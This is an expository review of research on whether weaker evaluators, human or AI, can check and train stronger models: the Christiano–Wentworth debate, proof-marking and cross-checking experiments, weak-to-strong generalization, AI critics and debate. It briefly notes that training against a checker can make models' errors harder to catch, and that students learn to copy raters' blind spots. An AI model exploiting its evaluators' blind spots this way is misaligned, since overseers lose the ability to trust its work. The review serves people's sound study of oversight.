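Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper that set out modern RLHF, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who doubts that people could check an AI system's contributions to alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano argued that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it, and that testing a computer chip is much easier than building one. But he added that judging software may require using it and getting clear explanations from whoever wrote it, and that judging a machine-learning paper usually takes more data than the paper contains.

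John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered the same year that this impression comes from problems whose solutions happen to be easy to check. For some other problems, checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can work out for every possible program whether it will stop. Christiano responded that a customer can send back any program that is too confusing to check and ask for a simpler one. That works as long as the customer realises there is a reason to be unsure.

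Checking is hardest when approval depends on the absence of faults. One word is enough to show that English allows three double letters in a row, but confirming that no word has four would mean searching the dictionary. To approve a program as secure, a reviewer must rule out every security hole, and Wentworth argued that doing so can take as much work as writing the program. Even mathematicians, who have clear standards, accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before anyone found the mistake.

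Christiano agreed that security holes are hard to find, but thought it easy to confirm one once someone has pointed it out. Christiano looked at a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth countered that flaws nobody can recognise would rarely come to anyone's attention, so the shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

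Wentworth also argued that people without expertise often cannot pick an expert. A customer who can't program can see whether an app runs but, even with a bigger budget, may not know to ask whether another programmer will be able to change it later.

### What each side expects

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this one. The middle column is Wentworth's best guess at what Christiano's view implies.

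| | If checking is generally easy | If checking is often hard |
|---|---|---|
| Household goods | Few have serious flaws that buyers overlook | Most have flaws that buyers overlook and would pay to fix |
| Alignment research done by AI | People can delegate it and get what they wanted | It usually has important flaws that people don't know to look for |
| Existing algorithms | Few large gains are left, because users notice bad software | AI finds very large gains soon after it surpasses people at writing numerical algorithms |

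Wentworth thinks these predictions can be tested, but that it would take a lot of work, because someone would have to research many ordinary products in depth. The two have already argued at length about whether single-hose portable air conditioners are any good.

The debate mixes the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy enough for the people who have to do it. A rater might find checking ten times easier than producing and still miss most errors. One reader objected that a refrigerator's hidden flaws count against the first claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. That is a fair defence of the first claim, but it doesn't help a buyer who never notices the flaws. Training depends on the second claim, because the reward signal can only reflect differences that the evaluator detects.

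### Marking competition proofs

Some experiments have had the same models both produce solutions and check them. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and similar contests. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier error. They marked 58% of the steps as right. Each model then marked its own steps.

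On all but a few problems, a model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had produced correctly. Pandit and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

But a model can pass this test with very little skill. If it approves every step, it agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are right, so its marking score equals its solving score. Suppose that a share *s* of the steps is right, and that the model approves right steps with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. Then:

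agreement with the experts = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

When *s* is 0.6, a model that approves 95% of right steps and 90% of wrong ones agrees with the experts 61% of the time. It appears to be better at checking than at producing, but its Youden's index is only 0.05.

Several of the 29 checkers Pandit and colleagues tested were about this lenient. Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply it approved about 98% of correct steps and 90% of incorrect ones. GPT-5 did much better, with a Youden's index of about 0.73 across all three models' solutions, so its advantage at checking was probably real.

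The lenient checkers tended to accept unsupported claims. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only a single value. The human marker objected, while an open model from ByteDance approved the step without mentioning the gap.

More reasoning helped some checkers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, for example, graded steps considerably better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. But taking a majority vote of up to 16 of its quick judgements was hardly better than using one, as one would expect if the model misses the same errors each time.

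Checking is not always easier than producing. Zhang cites a 2026 paper by Bandyopadhyay in which models were worse at evaluating their answers than at producing them on three of four question-answering benchmarks.

### Stronger models make subtler errors

When a model checks its own work, the checker and the producer are equally capable by definition. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when only the producer improves. It used 15 models both to answer questions and to check one another's answers. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. All had known answers, but the checkers did not see them.

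Checkers approved most correct answers regardless of which model produced them, but they caught a much smaller share of wrong answers as the producer got stronger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it approved every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its Youden's index for that model would be only 0.17.

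The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop is not simply a result of strong models failing on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Strong models were more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake to a wrong answer.

Gupta and Joshi cite the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 as evidence that a checker's errors change as a policy improves. They take the figure from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. The figure compares two different models, whereas training changes one model gradually. Gupta and Joshi treat the effect as a hypothesis for checkers that have an answer key.

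Code provides some similar evidence. In an exploratory follow-up to the MBPP study, Zhang had leading models look for bugs that the weak tests had missed. Even the best of them was far worse at finding bugs in leading models' programs than in a small model's. The follow-up covered only two leading models and one set of short tasks.

On harder problems, checkers made a different kind of error. They often rejected right answers, apparently because they solved the problem themselves and compared the results. Of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, 39.1% involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. Gupta and Joshi report that, overall, checkers in the same experiment rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A checker that works this way has to produce an answer to check one, so it loses much of the supposed advantage of checking over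 producing.

Using a more capable checker did not reliably help. On problems of medium difficulty, a checker's accuracy rose steadily with its ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and on hard reasoning problems it did not improve. When the producer was strong, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

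Checking helped most when the producer was fairly weak. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

Most of these models are small or old by current standards, and none had trained against the checker. Such training could make the remaining errors even harder to catch, as it did for the people who checked programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Human raters are also more like the checker in Zhou and colleagues' experiment than like a model marking its own work, because people do not become more capable with each new model release.

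### When the judge is no better than the model

Developers also use AI judges to estimate how often a new model is right. Experts' labels are expensive, so a developer might have a judge mark thousands of answers, have experts mark a few hundred of them, and correct the judge's bias by treating the experts' labels as true. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on this approach in 2024. According to Zhang's summary of the theorem, a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of true labels needed, however the developer corrects for its bias.

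To see where the half comes from, suppose a model gets 90 of every 100 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In the best case for the developer, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers, and its ten mistakes are all rejections of right ones. Every answer it approves is then right, but half of its 20 rejections are mistaken, and only an expert can tell which.

The number of true labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance that remains once the judge's verdict is known:

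- without the judge: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- with the judge: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

Dividing the first by the second gives 1.8, so 100 expert labels plus unlimited verdicts from the judge are worth 180 expert labels alone. This factor approaches 2 as the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy. If the judge instead approved some wrong answers, the factor would be smaller.

The limit does not apply if checking is easier than producing. If the same judge wrongly rejected five answers in every hundred instead of ten, each expert label would be worth 2.7 labels. But developers would most like to save on experts when evaluating their newest and strongest model, and often no judge is more accurate than that model. The theorem applies to measuring a model, not to whether a weaker judge's labels can still be useful for training.

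### Judging research proposals

Researchers can test how well a checker judges solutions to mathematics problems by using the known answers, but alignment research, which Christiano and Wentworth were arguing about, mostly has no such answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers will prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

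The test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues used the scores of other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. Those scores agreed with the right answers 77% of the time.

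The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Guessing on 92 pairs would produce a score of about 60% or more roughly 3% of the time, so one of 19 models could have got there by luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is weak evidence of some real skill. Three newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

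The models made some of their mistakes because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

It is less clear what the right answers represent. Nobody carried out the proposals, so each answer is one researcher's confident opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered view.

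Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgements, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. The 77% therefore comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for features associated with agreement. People would probably agree much less on an ordinary pair.

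The gap between 77% and 60% shows that researchers predict one another's preferences better than models do, but not that they are better at picking research that will succeed. Researchers who trained in the same small field may share mistaken tastes, and a model's disagreement with them could be an error or could reflect something they missed. Finding out would require carrying out a sample of the proposals, including some that the researchers rejected.

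These results are evidence against the idea that good research directions are easy to recognise, at least from a short proposal. They are weaker evidence against Christiano's view, because his examples were mostly finished work that a reader can test or question. The experiment did not measure how hard it is to write a good proposal, so it cannot show whether judging one is easier.

### What a proof checker settles

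In formal mathematics, a program can do the part of checking that people find hardest. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to follow. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a recent example. They concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly, but since the late 1970s computer scientists had suspected that no quick method exists for the permanent. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the number of additions and multiplications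 needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Someone who could never have found these proofs, or even followed them, can still run the checker. Its kernel ignores confident prose and rejects a proof with a subtle gap just as it rejects one with an obvious gap. The share of invalid proofs it catches should therefore not fall as the models that write them improve, whereas the catch rates in Zhou and colleagues' experiment did.

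People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If the definitions behind VP ≠ VNP had mistakenly allowed only n² operations for a grid with n rows, instead of any polynomial number, Lean would have accepted a proof of a much weaker result. A specialist has to read the definitions to rule out such an error. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and in an established field the specialist can compare the definitions with ones people have used for decades.

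Such mistakes are common in collections of formal problems that researchers use to test models. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five of these collections that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them backed by mechanical proof. Some statements were vacuous, so a model could prove them without solving the intended problem, and others were impossible for any model to prove as written.

Automatic translation into formal language can also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that turns a model's answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. About 15% of the answers it approved were wrong. Still, models trained with this system as the source of reward did about as well on average as models trained with the correct answers.

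Outside mathematics, writing the statement may take most of the effort. Wentworth argues that describing in a formal language what a program should do is usually at least as much work as writing the program, even when the customer knows what they want. A customer may also not know what they want. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI system proves mathematically to a shopper that a certain refrigerator is the best choice by the shopper's own long-term values. The shopper could have a program check every step, but could not tell whether the proof had started from the right account of those values.

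## Can a model learn more than a weaker evaluator can judge?

On tasks where researchers know the right answers, at least, a capable model trained on a weaker evaluator's labels often becomes more accurate than the labels because it does not reproduce all of the evaluator's mistakes. But it tends to copy mistakes that follow a simple pattern, and a blind spot that many raters share would probably produce such mistakes.

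### Training a large model on a small model's labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the experiments that Jan Leike later described. The researchers used a small language model in place of human raters. They trained it on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure how well it could do with full supervision.

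Their score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

For example, if the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points separating the supervisor from that model, or 75% of the gap. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0.

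The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. Results differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, such as whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
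| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The last task, reward modelling, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that without improvements, RLHF would probably work poorly on models more capable than people. They measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences, and did not train a policy against those models.

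Some simple changes helped. One was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, training models of intermediate size helped, with each one labelling examples for the next. Reward models improved when the student first learned to predict the text of the replies, without being told which ones people preferred. No method worked well on all three kinds of task.

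### How a student can outdo its teacher

A large language model can distinguish a favourable review from a hostile one before anyone trains it to classify reviews. The labels mainly need to indicate which distinction the developer wants, out of those the model can already make, and imperfect labels may be enough for that. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as after full training.

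The student also averages away mistakes that it cannot easily fit. Suppose four answers all deserve a score of 5, and the student represents them as equally good, so it has to give them the same score. The teacher scores them 4, 5, 6 and 7. The student matches these scores best by giving every answer 5.5.

- The teacher's average squared error is (1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5.
- The average squared difference between student and teacher, called the misfit, is 1.25.
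- The student's squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, which equals 1.5 − 1.25.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this result:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The proof resembles Pythagoras's theorem. The student learns the function closest to the teacher's labels among all the functions it can learn. If the truth is also one of those functions, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the teacher to the student and from the student to the truth.

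This holds under several conditions. The task must be to predict a number, with squared error as the measure. The student must be able to learn the correct function, or one close to it, and must have enough labels. The functions it can learn must also form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. Training only a model's final layer meets this last condition, but training the whole network generally does not.

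The theorem does not cover classification, which made up most of the tasks in the original experiments. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to classification, but only with an unusual training method that combines many final layers (for example, 100).

A developer who sees only that a student disagrees with its teacher can't tell whether the student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, so that the one with the better representation taught the other, the amount of disagreement roughly matched how much accuracy the student lost. The larger of two networks could also be the worse one if both had little data for learning their representations.

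In classification, a student can correct a teacher's mistake on an example that resembles many others the teacher labelled correctly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and skips all other reviews. The rule would wrongly label "incredible that anyone finished this film" positive. A student that represents the meaning of text would place that review near many negative ones, so it could not easily label the review positive without getting those wrong too. It could also classify reviews that the rule skipped. A student that only counts words could match the rule perfectly by looking for "incredible" and "horrible", and would learn nothing more.

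*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, May 2026) uses a proof to show how weak labels could bring out something a student has partly learned. The student is a simple neural network that has narrowed a relevant feature down to a small number of dimensions, *s*, but has not learned which direction within them matters. The weak labels supply that direction, and the number of training steps grows roughly as *s* to the power of 1.5, however many dimensions the input has. Under certain conditions, the student also keeps the other features it had learned, whereas ordinary training on correct rewards can damage features that resemble the target.

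The theorem assumes that the weak model has already learned the right feature fairly precisely. Its bound on the student's error cannot go below a minimum that depends partly on the weak model's own errors. The proof therefore helps explain how an imprecise weak model can be a good enough teacher, but it does not apply to one that has missed the feature altogether. The supporting experiments used synthetic data.

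### Mistakes the student copies

If the teacher in the four-answer example had scored every answer 6, the student would have done the same. The misfit would have been zero and the student would have learned the whole error, because it can easily fit a mistake that is the same every time.

Burns and colleagues varied the kind of mistakes in the labels while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. In one experiment on science questions, the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, because the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor's labels. When the researchers instead made labels equally inaccurate by reversing correct ones at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels.

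In another experiment, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to each question, in words such as "I think this is correct", so the student could match the labels by repeating the verdict. The average share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% when they rewarded the student for confidence.

Students copied some mistakes in the main experiments too. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, even before it had finished one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have increased the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points for reward models and 15 for language tasks, but the researchers needed correct labels to find that moment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong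 Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Its bounds for classification depend on the weak model's accuracy and calibration, and it advises against training the student for too long.

When raters share a blind spot, a student model can match their labels better by copying their mistakes than by judging correctly. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers and are right about 900 of them. They wrongly approve the other 100, which all contain an error but sound confident. A student that predicts which answers are correct will match 900 labels, while one that predicts what raters approve can match all 1,000. If the 100 mistakes were scattered at random, the student would have no pattern to learn, and predicting correctness would be its best option. The distinction between random and systematic errors matters in much the same way in reinforcement learning.

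### Choosing a teacher

Because a student filters out some errors and inherits others, the most accurate supervisor is not always the best teacher. In this invented example, four answers again deserve a score of 5, and the student has to give them all the same score:

| Teacher | Teacher's scores | Teacher's squared error | Student's score | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 3, 7, 3, 7 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
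| Always generous | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

In the theoretical paper *Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026), Li and Cai analyse students trained to minimise squared error whose predictions depend linearly on their supervisors' labels. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The only difference is that in the second situation the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error, and so inherits it.

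Li and Cai also simulated sets of supervisors and measured the rank correlation between each supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student. The correlation was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors had no structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai designed the simulation to show the effect and leave open how often it happens in practice.

Comparing supervisors with one another cannot reveal a bias they all share. Giving more weight to supervisors who agree with the others could even increase its effect, if the only one without the bias seems unreliable.

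### Discarding labels that are probably wrong

A developer can also keep the same teacher and train the student only on the teacher's more reliable labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether each of the teacher's labels was correct. The network learned from questions with known answers. They then used it to score the teacher's labels on other questions and gave the student only the labels with the highest scores.

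The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The last three columns come from training on equal numbers of examples.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
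| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trusted labels were almost as good as correct ones in the first two rows, and better in the third. In chess, this was mostly due to the puzzles the network selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, Qwen3-14B's score fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%. Some of the moves the dataset counted as wrong were stronger than the official answers, according to a chess engine. For OLMo2-13B, however, filtering left a 13-point gap.

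The first row also shows that gap recovered can overstate what a student learned from its teacher. Qwen3-14B was far better than its teacher before it saw any labels, so by Burns and colleagues' formula it would already have recovered (79.4 − 52.6)/(87.0 − 52.6) = 78% of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring recovery from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's.

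Their method needs a similar set of questions with known answers. It worked when the network learned from one set of multiple-choice questions and scored labels on another, but became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. To apply the idea to human raters, a developer would need enough cases where someone knew which ratings were wrong, and a substitute for the teacher's internal activity.

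In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) try to do without expert labels for individual steps of biological reasoning. They sort automated labels by whether several supervisors agree about a step and about similar steps. This may help identify ambiguous labels, but not mistakes that the supervisors share.

### When preferences change

A student model could learn the habits of one group of raters without learning what makes an answer good. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The datasets differed in their prompts, reply styles and methods of collecting preferences. A teacher model with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters labelled pairs of replies from one dataset, and a student with 8 billion learned from those labels. The researchers then tested both models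 on that dataset and on the other two in the same category.

Students' gains over their teachers varied widely. One Llama student trained on labels from the UltraFeedback dataset beat its teacher by 1.7 percentage points on that dataset, 5.8 points on HelpSteer3, and 0.6 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

The failure was less complete than the paper's title suggests. With ordinary training, students matched or beat their teachers in 23 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. They fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling in those tests, compared with 1.0 on familiar data. But Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of the 6.4 points to the weak labels, because students trained on the datasets' own labels also did worse on unfamiliar data. Keeping the student's internal representations close to their original state reduced the loss attributed to weak labels to 0.23 points, although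 one student trained this way still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on one dataset.

Gap recovered was of little use in some of these tests because the gap was so small. In one test, the model trained on the dataset's own labels was only 0.26 points more accurate than the teacher, so a Qwen student that beat the teacher by 0.45 points scored 173%.

Even the ceiling in these experiments measures agreement with recorded preferences. If the people or models that supplied those preferences never detected a certain flaw, a student that penalised it would appear wrong.

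### How far small models stand in for people

Human mistakes may be easier for a model to copy than a small model's mistakes. In the original experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, which is encouraging if people are like small models. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may predict what a person would say much better than what a small model would say. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. Some known human errors also depend on features that a model can easily detect, such as an assertive tone, which made annotators less likely to notice factual mistakes.

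The student models may also have had an unfair advantage, because their training text probably included, in some form, questions like those in the language tasks, along with the answers. If so, the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that people had already written down, which may be much easier than bringing out knowledge that no person has.

One of Burns and colleagues' experiments reduces this second concern. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs to train a newer model, the student. The student had previously learned from images without labels, so it had never seen the categories' names. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 41.5% of the gap. But the objects in the photographs were easy to see, so the experiment is weaker evidence about qualities that are hard to see.

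The supervisors also differ in how they learned. Burns and colleagues trained their small models on correct labels, as did Le and colleagues, if the recorded preferences count as correct. These models therefore had something like the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise. The labels they produced were inaccurate, but they had learned real cues. Someone who rates research plans may never have found out which plans worked, and could have learned cues that have little to do with quality.

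Burns and colleagues suggested checking the comparison directly by having children aged about eight or nine supervise the strongest models. The children would make human mistakes, and adults would know the correct answers. But the test would not remove the advantage models get from reading what adults have written.

### Noisy labels and missing cues

Weak-to-strong learning can overcome noise in an evaluator's labels. Suppose raters approve 90% of sound answers and 70% of answers with a certain flaw (a Youden's index of 0.2). They miss the flaw most of the time, but they still approve flawed answers less often than sound ones. A student model that can recognise the flaw and learns how likely raters are to approve each answer will score flawed answers lower every time, which makes it more consistent than any of the raters.

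If raters approve 90% of answers with the flaw and 90% of answers without it, the index is 0, and the student matches the labels best by ignoring the flaw, even if it can recognise it. If raters approve flawed answers more often, the student matches the labels best by favouring flawed answers.

The student might still learn to penalise a hidden flaw by generalising from errors that raters notice. Raters who reject obvious bugs presumably don't want subtle ones either, and a capable model may represent both as bugs. But labels on obvious bugs fit two rules equally well, one that penalises all bugs and one that penalises only the bugs people notice. If the training data also includes subtle bugs that raters approved, it fits the second rule better.

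Developers could leave cases that raters cannot judge out of the training data, so that training no longer rewards the student for copying the raters' errors on them. The student would then have to generalise from easy cases to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with correct labels, with mixed results. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on other fairly easy puzzles but not on the hardest ones.

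Confirming that a student has surpassed its evaluator is also difficult, because calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels for the test questions and for training the model that sets the ceiling.

Li and Cai construct two situations that no one without correct labels could tell apart, even by training any number of students on unlimited unlabelled data. In one, the student's squared error is 3 points lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 point higher.

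Fairly few correct labels may be enough to decide how much to trust each supervisor. In Li and Cai's model, with *m* supervisors and *n* correct labels, the expected loss from weighting the supervisors badly is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however large the student is. Five supervisors would need about four times as many correct labels as two. But correct labels, like gold items, can come only from an evaluator that can detect a flaw, or from the flaw's eventual consequences.

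## How far can help extend what an evaluator perceives?

Help extends what an evaluator perceives when it points to something the evaluator can check, such as a line of code or a quotation. It does much less when the evaluator has to take the helper's word. Researchers have tried AI critics, debates between models, teams of people and AI, and longer training for human evaluators.

### Critiques

An evaluator with a critique can check the claim that a particular sentence or line is wrong, instead of having to search the whole answer for flaws.

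The early evidence comes from OpenAI models that are now long out of date. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries, sometimes giving them eight model-written critiques to consult. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had planted and tried to hide. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The share of their objections that the researchers considered valid hardly changed (71% and 73%), so they weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested. However, the participants were told to read only as much of the original text as they needed, so the critiques may have helped partly by reducing how much they had to read.

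A critique can help only if the critic states the flaw. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries, then chose the better one in two ways. They used either the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw, or its written critiques, with a person judging how serious each critique was. Using the estimates led to better choices, which suggests that the model could recognise flaws it did not put into words. The gap was about the same in larger models. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, however, critiques did better than estimates. The estimates may also have relied partly on a summary's style, in which case there was no particular flaw to state.

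Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and the critic caught substantially more of them than other contractors did. Those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors fell behind mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know a particular library or the bug was very hard to spot. Much of the critic's advantage may therefore have come from being more thorough.

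The study also used natural bugs, but a human rater had already caught each of them, so they are weak evidence about the bugs that people overlook. A better test used ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critic objected to one of these answers, a reviewer who saw the objection found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who had no critique lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much in only 6% of cases. Some of this difference probably arose because the critic picked out the weaker answers, not because it helped reviewers see more in them.

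Critics that caught more real bugs also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than people working without it. An evaluator who believes an invented bug is real will reject good code, so a critic can lead evaluators to accept less bad code but reject more good code.

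Finding more bugs does not guarantee better judgments about whether a program is correct. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes an experiment in which people made these judgments without running the programs. They did better on average with a critic's help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested more recent models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual grid puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, another copy of the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The table compares this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer. The gains are in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal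 weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the top three rows, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with the critic's help, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

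In the bottom two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer much less often after the critic had given its view, and tended to report the critic's disagreement as if it were evidence. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it checks answers better than the judge does and the judge verifies what it says. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone is enough.

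Letting the proposer and critic reply to each other made no measurable difference. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

### Why debate might need only one judgement

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In the ideal case, the judge has to settle only one small point.

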